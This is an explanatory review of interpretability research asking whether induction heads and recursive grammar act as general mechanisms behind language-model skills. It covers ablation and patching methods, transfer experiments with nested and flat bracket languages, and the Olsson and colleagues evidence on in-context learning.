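# Induction heads and recursive grammar as general mechanisms behind language model skills

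## What the hypothesis claims and the concepts it needs

Large language models are programs that continue text. People use them to translate, answer questions, write software and continue a pattern from a few examples. Developers don't program these skills by hand. The skills emerge when a model trains on a very large body of text. The general-mechanism hypothesis is that a few mechanisms, which work the same way whatever the text is about, support many of these skills. The rival modular account is that different skills, or families of skills, rest on largely separate parts of the model. The two main candidates for general mechanisms are the induction head, an identified part of the model that continues repeated patterns, and recursive grammar, a structure in the training text that the model may learn to use.

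In-context learning means that a model predicts better because of what the prompt contains, with no change to its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Three prompts illustrate the rather different tasks it covers. In the first, a story introduces a Mrs Abernathy and, a page later, breaks off at "Good morning, Mrs". A competent model will supply the surname, which it only needs to copy from the prompt. In the second, a word list runs "pomme: apple, chien: dog, pain:" and stops. The model will supply "bread", which appears nowhere in the prompt, so it must draw on what it learned in training. In the third, a short program contains the lines `width = ask("width")` and `height = ask("height")`, followed by `depth =`. The model will supply `ask("depth")`, which is mostly a copy, with one word swapped.

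One could describe all three as finding an earlier place in the text that resembles the current one and continuing as the text did there. This makes a single mechanism plausible, but three separate mechanisms could also fit the description, and one has to look inside the model to tell which is the case.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) and so on. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Mechanistic Indicators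 of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) points out that this simple objective reveals little about how a model meets it.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are made of stacked layers. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers. In every layer, the attention heads and an MLP block take these vectors as input and add their results back. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Apart from some rescaling, the residual stream at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the heads and MLP blocks have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes out this sum in full. Researchers can therefore remove one term from the sum and run the rest of the model without it.

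Attention heads move information between positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, separate a head's work into two computations, one for where to read and one for what to copy:

```
weight(i, j) = softmax over j of ( x_i · W_QK · x_jᵀ / √d )
output(i)    = sum over j ≤ i of  weight(i, j) · x_j · W_OV
```

Here x_i is the vector at the current position, x_j is the vector at an earlier position (or the current one), and d is the size of the head. The matrix W_QK scores how well each position matches the current one, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The matrix W_OV determines what the head carries over from the positions with high weights. Since the matrices are separate, two heads can read from the same position and copy different things, such as the spelling of a word and its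 meaning.

An MLP block works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons compares the vector at that position with a learned pattern and, depending on the match, adds another learned vector to the residual stream. Much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen in these blocks.

A circuit is a small set of model parts, with their connections, that is causally responsible for a behaviour. An induction head belongs to a circuit because it depends on another head in an earlier layer. The parts can be whole heads and MLP blocks, called components here, or single neurons, and the choice makes a large difference to the count. The models in Li and Subramani (2026), *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, have between 234 and 1,188 components but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

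### Correlation, ablation and patching

If a head attends to "Abernathy" whenever the model is about to repeat the name, that correlation is only weak evidence that the head does the repeating. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) make the same criticism of probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations (the numbers its parts produce as it runs). A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, just as someone with good enough equipment might recover a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond, even though the pond makes no use of the word. Researchers therefore have to intervene on a model to find out what it uses.

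Ablation is the blunter intervention, in which the researcher sets a part's output to zero, or to its average value, and checks which behaviour gets worse. Removing almost any part does some damage, so ablation needs a control. Li and Subramani remove a circuit, then separately remove a random set of the same size with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. They divide the difference in accuracy between these two ablated models by the accuracy of the intact model. If accuracy is 90 per cent for the intact model, 80 per cent without the random set and 35 per cent without the circuit, the result is (80 − 35) / 90, or 0.5. Even with a control, ablation can understate a part's importance, because another part may do the same work in its absence.

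Patching moves an activation from one run of the model into another. Feucht and colleagues used it to look for heads that copy whole words. Their clean prompt had random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and the opening piece "w". In the corrupted prompt, they replaced the first half with other tokens so that nothing pointed to "waxwing". They then moved the output of a single head from the clean run into the corrupted one, at the position just before "w", and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose. A head that raises the probability of a token two steps ahead is probably carrying the entire word. A second test used random tokens instead of words and measured the probability of the next token, to find heads that copy token by token. Few heads ranked high on both tests.

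Feucht and colleagues then distinguished the two groups by ablating each in Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, and giving the model lists of ten words to repeat, translate or otherwise transform. Without the whole-word heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Without the token-by-token heads, it could still translate but failed to copy nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words in both cases. When they removed 32 token-by-token heads from the related Llama-3-8b and prompted it to copy a Python loop, it wrote an equivalent one-line version instead. The two groups were less clearly separated in Pythia-6.9b, another of the four models they tested.

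This bears on Mrs Abernathy and the French word list. At least in some models, exact repetition and translation depend on partly different heads, so no single set of heads accounts for both. The two sets may still perform the same kind of operation, and Feucht and colleagues regard both as forms of induction.

Ablation tests whether a circuit is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers keep the circuit and replace all other activations with those from a corrupted run. Small circuits rarely pass both tests, and Barez and colleagues say that a circuit usually explains 60 to 80 per cent of the behaviour.

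### Grammar, nesting and recursion

The other candidate is not a part of the model at all. A grammar is a set of rules for building sentences by replacing symbols with other symbols or with words. Here is a small one, in which S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase and N for a noun, while VT and VI are verbs with and without an object:

```
S  → NP VI
NP → the N
NP → the N that NP VT
N  → cat | dog | rat
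VT → chased | bit
VI → slept
```

A sentence comes out of it in steps:

```
S
NP VI
the N that NP VT VI
the cat that NP VT VI
the cat that the N VT VI
the cat that the dog chased slept
```

A grammar is recursive when a phrase can contain a phrase of the same kind, so that structures nest without limit. The rule with NP on both sides of the arrow makes this possible because it places a noun phrase (NP) inside another. Applying the rule again to the inner phrase gives "the cat that the dog that the rat bit chased slept". The grammar allows this sentence, but at about this depth of nesting human readers can no longer follow it.

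Attaching probabilities to the rules makes this a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG). "Context-free" means that a rule can apply to its symbol regardless of the symbols around it. Suppose the plain noun phrase has probability 0.7 and the nested one 0.3, the nouns are equally likely, and so are the two object-taking verbs. The sentence derived above then has probability 0.3 × ⅓ × 0.7 × ⅓ × ½, a little over one per cent. The chance of at least two levels of nesting is 0.3², or nine per cent, and each further level multiplies the chance by another 0.3.

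To predict such text well, a model has to keep track of which phrases are still open and close the most recent one first, as with brackets. After "the cat that the dog", two verbs are still to come, and the first belongs with "the dog". Copying doesn't help here because nothing is repeated. Programs nest in the same way, with conditions inside loops and lists inside lists, which makes recursion look like a candidate for a general mechanism. But the grammar describes only the text. It doesn't establish how a model processes that text internally, or whether it does so in the same way for English and Python.

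### What "general" and "modular" mean

A mechanism is general, as the term is used here, if it applies the same procedure whatever the content. Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction between kinds of mental faculty. *Modularity* (Samuels, 2026) contrasts a faculty of judgment that handles both music and mathematics with the view of Franz Joseph Gall, who around 1800 proposed a separate faculty for each. Both views allow a faculty to have a specialised function, but only Gall's restricts it to a particular subject.

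The distinction also applies to induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, stress that the rule an induction head follows (if B came after A earlier, expect B after A again) holds regardless of what A and B are. An induction head is therefore general even though it does one narrow job. A part that served only French vocabulary would not be general by this standard, however many kinds of French exercise it helped with.

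The philosopher Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) popularised the word "module". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features that Fodor used to characterise modules. They include a restricted subject matter, fast and automatic operation, and "informational encapsulation", which means that a module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind. Fodor applied the idea to perception and language and denied that general reasoning is modular.

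Only some of this fits a language model. Fodor thought of modules as innate, while a transformer acquires all its skills in training. Encapsulation also fits poorly, because every component can in principle read whatever earlier ones wrote to the residual stream. The idea of dedicated machinery still applies, as does one of its classic signs, selective breakdown. Some people with brain injuries lose the ability to recognise faces and little else. Feucht and colleagues liken the effects of their ablations to a reading disorder in which a patient read CANARY aloud as "parrot", roughly preserving the meaning but losing the spelling. Selective breakdown is limited evidence of dedicated machinery, though, because the same circuitry, in a brain or a model, can serve several functions.

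A skill also need not fall under just one of the two accounts. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models run many different mechanisms in parallel, from memorised fragments to compact general procedures. A model might use more than one of these at once to translate "pain".

### Four readings of "underlies"

Much of the disagreement comes from the verb. To say that a general mechanism "underlies" many skills can mean at least four things:

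- (a) Many skills need the same parts when the model runs.
- (b) The same algorithm recurs in different parts.
- (c) The formation of one mechanism during training makes later skills possible.
- (d) One property of the training text gives rise to many mechanisms.

Only (a) directly contradicts the modular account. A model with one copying head for names, another for translation and a third for code would satisfy (b) and still be modular. Claims (c) and (d) are about where the mechanisms came from, and mechanisms with a common origin could still end up entirely separate.

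Olsson and colleagues illustrate (b) with three heads from a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters (its adjustable weights). One head repeated names and phrases from a passage of *Harry Potter*. Another linked matching words in English, French and German. The third handled lines such as "June lion: 0", where the digit depended on the categories of the two words, and put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. All three also continued repeated sequences of random tokens, which is the behavioural test for an induction head, so it is plausible that they share an algorithm. But the researchers picked these heads as examples and had no ablations for models of this size, so the finding cannot show that any of the tasks needs its head, as (a) would require.

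Evidence for (a) can also leave (b) open. Li and Subramani found that removing the components important for one task hurt performance on an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own components. The gap was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits. But most of the shared components were whole MLP blocks, each containing thousands of neurons, and the tasks overlap much less at the level of neurons. Two tasks can therefore use the same block but different neurons within it.

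Even a shared attention head may not do the same thing each time. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models statements about which of three points had arrows between them, then varied the question. In two models, they also edited an early activation so that the model answered from a different statement, though the written instruction had not changed. After the edit, the same heads responded to different facts and influenced later parts of the model differently. A defender of (b) could fairly reply that a head might follow one routine, "fetch whichever fact the task calls for", with only the requested fact changing. The experiment does not rule this out, but it does mean that finding the same head in two circuits is not enough to establish a common algorithm.

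Testing reading (c) requires intervening in training, either by preventing the mechanism from forming or by making it form sooner. As Barez and colleagues observe, ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the behaviour needs the head at that point in training, not that the head's formation caused the skill to develop. A mechanism might also help a skill to form and later become dispensable, so that ablating it then has no effect on the skill. Showing that the mechanism and the skill appear at the same time is not enough either, because they may share a cause. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, suggesting that the model may have learned at that moment to combine layers in general, with induction heads as just one product.

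Testing (d) requires varying the training text. Barez and colleagues mention one such result, in which attention focused on a few positions emerges abruptly and depends on repetition in the training data. Claims about recursive grammar usually start as claims of type (d). Nested text might lead a model to develop two mechanisms that share no components, one for matching verbs to subjects and another for closing brackets in code. If training without nested text then damaged both abilities, the result would support (d) but would not be evidence for or against (a).

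## Training on music, code and brackets helps with human language (2020–2022)

Nesting was an obvious candidate for a general mechanism because linguists had already proposed that it plays this role in people. In *The Faculty of Language*, Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002) distinguished a broad and a narrow faculty of language. The broad faculty includes hearing and speech, the concepts that people put into words, and a computational core that builds sentences. The narrow faculty is this core alone. They hypothesized that the core consists only of recursion, and that recursion is the only part of the language faculty unique to humans.

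They gave recursion this status because it produces unlimited sentences from a limited stock of words. English has no longest sentence, since a speaker can put "Mary thinks that" in front of any sentence, much as one can add one to any number. They also suggested that recursion may have evolved for something other than communication, such as counting, navigation or keeping track of social relations. If so, it would be a general mechanism in the sense used here.

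The proposal was controversial from the start. Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky told critics that they had meant it as a "testable hypothesis", not a blanket statement about language. Jackendoff and Pinker (2005) replied that the ability to combine words is spread across the words and constructions of a language, with no need for a special core. Although this debate was not about neural networks, it suggests an experiment with them. If recursion is what a learner needs, a network first trained only on recursion should learn human language more easily.

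### The 2020 transfer experiment

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, ran this experiment on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates a memory as it goes. They trained a three-layer LSTM on a first "language", such as piano music, then froze it and trained only new word vectors for Spanish. The vectors can record what each Spanish word is like, but any skill at relating words to one another had to come from the earlier training. Each language had its own vocabulary, so even "Chile" in English and "Chile" in Spanish were unrelated tokens.

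They measured success by perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

```
perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · sum over i of log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )
```

A perplexity of 170 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 170 equally likely words, so lower is better.

The music came from 172 hours of classical piano performances, encoded with 310 different tokens. The code was Java without its comments. To isolate recursion, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky invented a bracket language in which a number opens a pair and the same number closes it. At each step, a program either opened a new pair, with probability 0.4, or closed the most recent open one, with probability 0.6. A control language also had pairs but didn't nest them. The program placed each number twice, regardless of where other pairs began and ended, and drew the distance between the two copies from the typical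 distances between related words in Spanish.

```
nested:  7 42 42 7 5 5
flat:    7 42 7 5 42 5
```

These were the average perplexities on Spanish over five runs:

| First training | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally likely | 513.7 |
| Random words, with Spanish frequencies | 493.2 |
| Piano music | 256.2 |
| Nested pairs | 171.0 |
| Flat pairs | 170.3 |
| Java code | 139.1 |
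| Turkish | 118.5 |
| English | 85.3 |
| Spanish | 52.3 |

Training on music nearly halved the perplexity, and training on nested pairs lowered it further. Flat pairs did just as well as nested pairs. The gap between the two bracket languages was less than one point, smaller than the standard deviations across runs (1.0 and 1.5). This weakens the case for the recursion hypothesis, which the music and nested-pair results would otherwise appear to support.

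This counts against recursion as the source of the benefit. Both bracket languages consist of pairs and have the word frequencies of Spanish, but only one of them nests. If the benefit had come from nesting, removing the nesting should have reduced it, and it did not. In both languages an earlier token predicts a later one, so the network must keep track of what it has read. In the flat language this is close to plain copying, since the second member of each pair repeats the first. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky concluded that recursion was sufficient for the gain but not necessary. They added that a network trained on nested pairs may well have learned the hierarchy and used it for Spanish. Equal scores only mean that doing so was no more useful than being able to look back at one relevant token.

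The control was flawed, though, because its distances came from Spanish, which gave the flat language information about the target that the nested language lacked. The nested language might have done better in a fairer comparison. Java also outperformed both bracket languages by about 31 points with less than a tenth as much training text, so code must contain something useful that neither pairing nor nesting captures. Every human language tested did better than Java, and those with grammars closer to Spanish tended to do best.

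Of the four readings, the experiment could support (d), that a property of the training text gives rise to the useful machinery. That property would be pairing at a distance, with or without nesting. Freezing the network doesn't establish (a), even though the same weights served music and then Spanish, because the network had no other weights to use. If it had been free to learn both, it might have used different weights for each. The result also provides no direct evidence about induction heads, because an LSTM has no attention heads.

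### Nested and flat pairs in later studies

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky wondered whether transformers would behave differently. Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, repeated the test with both kinds of network, again frozen, and with English as the target. They also questioned the use of identical numbers for the two members of a pair. In human language, related words are usually different, like "I" and "am". So they added versions in which the opening and closing tokens differed, as real brackets do. The perplexities on English were as follows:

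| Members of a pair | LSTM, flat | LSTM, nested | Transformer, flat | Transformer, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 232.9 | 203.8 | 191.9 | 212.4 |
| Different | 187.2 | 175.7 | 175.7 | 160.6 |

With identical members, nesting had a better average in the LSTM, but the runs varied too much for the difference to be significant, and nesting had a worse average in the transformer. With different members, nesting did better in both networks. It also did better when Ri and Tsuruoka trained transformers to fill in hidden words and then used them to work out the grammatical structure of English sentences.

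This partly restores the case for nesting, but nesting may have helped simply by keeping related tokens close. Ri and Tsuruoka's nested language closed pairs with probability 0.6, so more than half of its pairs were next to each other. In the flat language they shuffled the pairs at random, which puts the two members of a pair about a third of a sentence apart on average. Their follow-up test, which measured how well the neighbouring words could be recovered from a network's output at a given word, also suggests that closeness mattered. Among the transformers that had learned to fill in hidden words, those trained on nested text preserved the nearest neighbours much better. Ri and Tsuruoka tentatively concluded that the networks transfer "position-aware context dependence", the knowledge that the words at particular nearby positions are highly informative about a word, which is much weaker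 than recursion.

They also found that an LSTM trained on unrelated random words did worse than one with untrained weights, presumably because it had learned to ignore its input. The random baselines of 2020 were therefore probably too easy to beat, and the drop from 493 to 256 overstates music's contribution. The comparison between nested and flat pairs doesn't depend on these baselines.

In *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2021) stayed closer to ordinary practice. They trained transformers on artificial data and then let all the weights adapt to six English tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Without pretraining, the average score was 61.6. Pretraining on nested pairs added 12.0 points, and flat pairs added up to 14.5, about as much as Kannada, an Indian language, at 14.7. English added 20.5. In the flat languages, the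 gain grew with the distance allowed within a pair, from 7.2 points for adjacent tokens to 14.5 for a maximum distance of 128. So shorter distances aren't always better, and a comparison of nested and flat text is hard to interpret unless it controls for distance.

Some of this transfer was shallow. The model trained on nested pairs was 79 per cent accurate at deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Chiang and Lee then replaced each sentence with a copy of the question, so that the correct response was always no. The model's accuracy fell to 1 per cent, while the model trained on English scored 65 per cent. The model trained on nested pairs had apparently learned to label a sentence an answer whenever its words overlapped with the question's. The model trained on Kannada scored only 9 per cent, so the weakness wasn't limited to artificial data.

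The best-controlled comparison is *Injecting structural hints* (Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, 2023), which used transformers the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and gave the two members of each pair different tokens. The nested language was a Dyck language, in which brackets of many types must close in the right order. The crossing language was a Shuffle-Dyck language, in which every bracket must close but different types may cross. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky copied the distances between partners from the nested language to the crossing one, which removed the flaw in the 2020 comparison. The models trained first on one of these languages and then on English, Japanese or Basque, a design close to what researchers have called pre-pretraining since 2025.

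The crossing language gave the lowest perplexity in all three human languages. The nested language came next, followed by a language in which each block of ten random tokens appeared twice in a row, and then by random tokens. Adding 1 per cent of crossing brackets to the nested language lowered perplexity by 5 points on average, and adding 10 per cent lowered it by 9. A possible explanation from linguistics is that human languages are not purely nested. In "Harry eats beans, and Fred potatoes", the missing verb creates a link that a context-free grammar cannot handle.

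Papadimitriou and Jurafsky still regard recursion as a strong bias for learning language, since nesting easily beat the simpler controls, but they dispute that it is a necessary one. The poor results from the repeated blocks are weak evidence about induction heads, because each repeat came exactly ten tokens after the original. A model could predict it by looking ten places back, without searching for a match as an induction head does.

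### Language models reused on images and proteins

Other researchers studied transfer in the opposite direction, from language to other kinds of data. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze GPT-2's attention heads and MLP blocks and tested it on seven non-language tasks, including recalling strings of bits, recognising images and classifying proteins. They retrained only the input and output layers, the position vectors and some scaling parameters, in one case 0.086 per cent of the model. The frozen model did about as well as transformers trained entirely on the task. On small colour photographs, its accuracy was 72.1 per cent, against 70.3 per cent for the fully trained transformer. Lu and colleagues took this as support for the idea that language models learn computations that work on any kind of data.

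Their own controls weakened the case for language pretraining. A frozen model first trained on images did about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tasks, though worse on proteins. They also tried random weights whose average and spread matched GPT-2's in each layer. On handwritten digits, this raised accuracy from 91.7 per cent with ordinary random weights to 97.2, close to GPT-2's 98.0, but it lowered accuracy on colour photographs. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from well-scaled weights rather than anything GPT-2 had learned to compute.

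The main claim did not last the year. Lu and colleagues had used a single learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the weights, for almost everything. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks with a wide range of learning rates and chose the best for each model. Accuracy, in per cent, came out like this:

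| | Nested list operations | Handwritten digits | Colour photographs | Photographs, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, trained on language | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Fully trained, random start | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Fully trained, language start | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Frozen models did worse than fully trained ones on every task, usually by a wide margin. The results still support a narrower claim, that weights pretrained on language work better than random weights when both are frozen, and are sometimes a better starting point when the whole model is trained.

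The first column matters most for recursion because its task is to evaluate nested expressions, such as the largest of 4, 3 and (the smallest of 2 and 3). Rothermel and colleagues found that the original code had cut off the longer expressions and dropped the closing brackets, so the 2021 score on this task meant very little. When they fixed the code and trained all the weights, starting from a language model gave no advantage. If GPT-2 had learned a general procedure for nesting, one would expect it to help on this task.

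Later work also made success with frozen weights look less impressive. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze two-layer transformers at their random starting weights and trained only the input and output embeddings. The wide versions scored 100 per cent at judging whether brackets balance and at finding the value that had followed a marker earlier in the prompt. On the second task, the attention pattern resembled an induction head's. So a frozen model can succeed at a new task even if its earlier training created no mechanism for it. The fair measure is how much a pretrained model outperforms one with random weights, which Lu and colleagues did report.

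### How people read the evidence in 2022

Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that models already trained on language learned control tasks and games from recorded attempts three to six times faster than models starting from scratch. Numendil (2022) combined this with the frozen-transformer result and two other papers in *Transformer language models are doing something more general*, a post labelled "speculative" on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI. The post proposed that well-trained transformers all end up in the same small region of possible weights, whatever their task, and that most of training goes into getting there. If so, today's huge models would contain a far smaller and more efficient one. Numendil guessed that induction heads might connect the statistics of language to in-context learning.

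The post is now useful mainly as a record of how such transfer looked at the time. It in effect proposes both (b), that the same solution recurs in separate models, and (c), that forming this solution makes later skills possible. The transfer experiments couldn't establish either claim because they only compared scores. The post also relied on Lu and colleagues without mentioning the correction that Rothermel and colleagues had published a year earlier.

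Some commenters were more careful. One, zoop, doubted that a more compact model would necessarily need less data to train. Hastings asked whether learning from examples in a prompt works only for tasks already represented in the training data. DanArmak saw a tension in the argument, because the better a skill transfers to other domains, the less it can depend on what is special about language.

DanArmak turned out to have a point about robot control. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaced Wikipedia with sequences of 100 arbitrary symbols, in which each symbol depended only on the one before. It reports an average score over twelve sets of recorded attempts of 67.7 with no earlier training, 69.9 with Wikipedia and 73.6 with the arbitrary symbols. Even symbols drawn independently at random did better than Wikipedia, although learning to copy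 or nest would not help a model predict them.

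## Induction heads are found and tied to in-context learning (2021–2022)

The transfer experiments did not show which parts of a network produced the benefit. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic worked out from the weights how some very small transformers predict text. Their paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied models with no MLP blocks and only one or two layers of attention heads. The researchers found induction heads in the two-layer models. Three months later, Olsson and colleagues, an overlapping group, proposed that such heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too.

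### The circuit on a short example

In the sequence "a b c a b", the obvious guess for the next token is c, because c followed b last time. An induction circuit makes this prediction using two attention heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position it attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. Each position then holds its own token and a mark for the one before it:

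```
position            1    2    3    4    5
token               a    b    c    a    b
mark: preceded by   –    a    b    c    a
```

The induction head works in the later layer. At position 5, its query-key matrix, W_QK, compares the current token, b, with the marks at all positions. Only position 3 has the mark b, so it gets most of the attention. If the match scores 4 and the other four positions score 0, the softmax gives position 3 a weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 4), or 0.93. The output-value matrix, W_OV, then carries the token at position 3, c, to position 5, which makes c more likely to be the next token.

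Only W_QK uses the mark and only W_OV uses c, so the circuit can continue a pattern of tokens that never occurred together in training.

The same steps can be written in symbols. Let e(t) be the starting vector of token t and W_prev the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. Leaving out scaling and any other heads, the vector at position j after the first layer, and the part of the induction head's score that matters, are

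```
x_j          = e(t_j) + e(t_j−1) · W_prev
score(i, j)  = e(t_i) · W_QK · W_prevᵀ · e(t_j−1)ᵀ  +  other terms
```

The attention score for position j compares the current token with the token before j. If the product W_QK · W_prevᵀ matches each token with itself, the score is high when the two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues checked the weights of a two-layer model and found that its induction heads had this matching property. The heads' output-value matrices also raised the probability of whatever token the head attended to. When the model was given random tokens repeated three times, so that knowledge of ordinary text couldn't help, the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. When the current token had not occurred before, they attended to a special start token and had almost no effect.

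Actual circuits are more complicated than this. After publication, the researchers found a bug in the software behind one of their diagrams. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so they probably match on more than one token. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different method in GPT-2, in which the earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and fetches their position, and the later head attends to the position after that. Both methods predict c after "a b c a b", so two heads can behave alike on this test with different algorithms.

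### Why one attention layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, where a head reads depends on a comparison of the current token with each earlier token, and perhaps of their positions. The comparison doesn't include what came before each earlier token. For example, "b c a d b" should continue with c, and "b d a c b" should continue with d, but the final b has the same earlier tokens to read from in both. A head could get both right by always reading three places back, but repeats in real text occur at all distances.

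One-layer models therefore rely on associations memorised in training. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* illustrates this with the prompt "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". A one-layer model can supply "Smith" because it has learned that names follow "Doctor" and that "Smith" is a name. If the doctor is called Gigamuru, the one-layer model fails because it has no such association. A two-layer model can search the prompt for the word that followed "Doctor" earlier. In one of the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined, ten of the twelve heads mostly did this cruder kind of copying.

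The memorised associations also have odd side effects. A single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it carries over the same information from "keep" whether the current word is "in" or "at".

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) later proved that this limit holds for any one-layer transformer of reasonable size. To solve the task on a text of n tokens, a one-layer model's size, measured as the number of heads times the length of the vectors times the bits of numerical precision, has to grow in proportion to n. A two-layer model can keep the number of heads and the vector length fixed, and its precision need only grow with the logarithm of n.

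In the proof, Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has the number of one place in the list and wants the bit at that place. Only Alice may send a message, and she doesn't know his number, so she must send at least k bits. The proof encodes this problem as a sequence in which one of Bob's symbols precedes each of Alice's bits. His symbol is a question mark at the chosen place and a zero everywhere else, and the sequence ends with another question mark. Continuing the pattern means producing the bit that followed the first question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

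In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the earlier positions. Alice can compute her tokens' share of that average without knowing Bob's number, and sending it to him takes a number of bits proportional to the model's size. If the model always gave the right answer, Bob could use this message to find that answer, so the model's size must be at least about k. A second layer avoids the problem because the first layer can attach Bob's question mark to Alice's bit before any averaging.

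### The prefix-matching score

The weights of a large model are much harder to read, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier match, and it must raise that token's probability. The prefix-matching score measures the first property. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write it for a sequence of n random tokens that appears twice:

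```
score = (1/n) · sum over i from n+1 to 2n of  weight(i, i − n + 1)
```

Suppose n is 3 and the text is "g k r g k r". A head might distribute its attention like this:

| Current position | Current token | Position to attend to | Attention paid to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | g | 2 (k) | 0.9 |
| 5 | k | 3 (r) | 0.8 |
| 6 | r | 4 (g) | 0.7 |

Its score is the average, 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over all positions so far would score (1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) / 3, or about 0.21. A text this short makes a poor test. With the 50 random tokens that Aoyama and colleagues used, evenly spread attention would score only about 0.014. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens four times in a row and averaged over ten such sequences.

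The prefix-matching score measures only where a head reads, so they added a copying score, from −1 to 1, for what the head does with the token it reads. Both scores vary continuously, so no sharp line separates induction heads from other heads. Some heads in their larger models scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores, so they found the token that would continue the repeat and made it less likely.

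### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLP blocks, and the six "full-scale" models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest either had a modified attention layer or served as comparisons for those that did. They trained each model once, saving 200 snapshots of each small model and 14 or 15 of each full-scale one.

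They wanted a measure of in-context learning that didn't depend on a choice of tasks. The loss on a token is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. If a model makes use of what it has read, its loss should fall as the text goes on. Their in-context learning score is

```
score = average loss at token 500 − average loss at token 50
```

This number is negative when the context helps, and its size measures the amount of in-context learning. Early in training, the drop in loss was less than 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It then grew to about 0.4 within a short window and stayed there. A drop of 0.4 nats means that the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as high at token 500 as at token 50.

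The window ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or from 1 to 3 billion in the small models. For the large models, this was perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training. During the window, the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply and the training loss briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in its curve. The ordinary one-layer models showed none of these changes.

The researchers also compared the models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. Most of the differences involved repeated words. The models improved at finishing "Dursleys", which had already come up several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had so far been followed by "Dursley". An induction head would cause both changes.

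### The claim and its six supports

Olsson and colleagues called their case "preliminary and indirect evidence" that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. They made six arguments for this and rated each one separately for small and large models. Their ratings for the claim about *most* in-context learning were as follows, with a dash where an argument didn't apply:

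| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
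| Some induction heads also handle abstract patterns | – | – | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should produce in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |

They were more confident that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning, rating the evidence for this as strong and causal in both kinds of small model and as medium in large ones.

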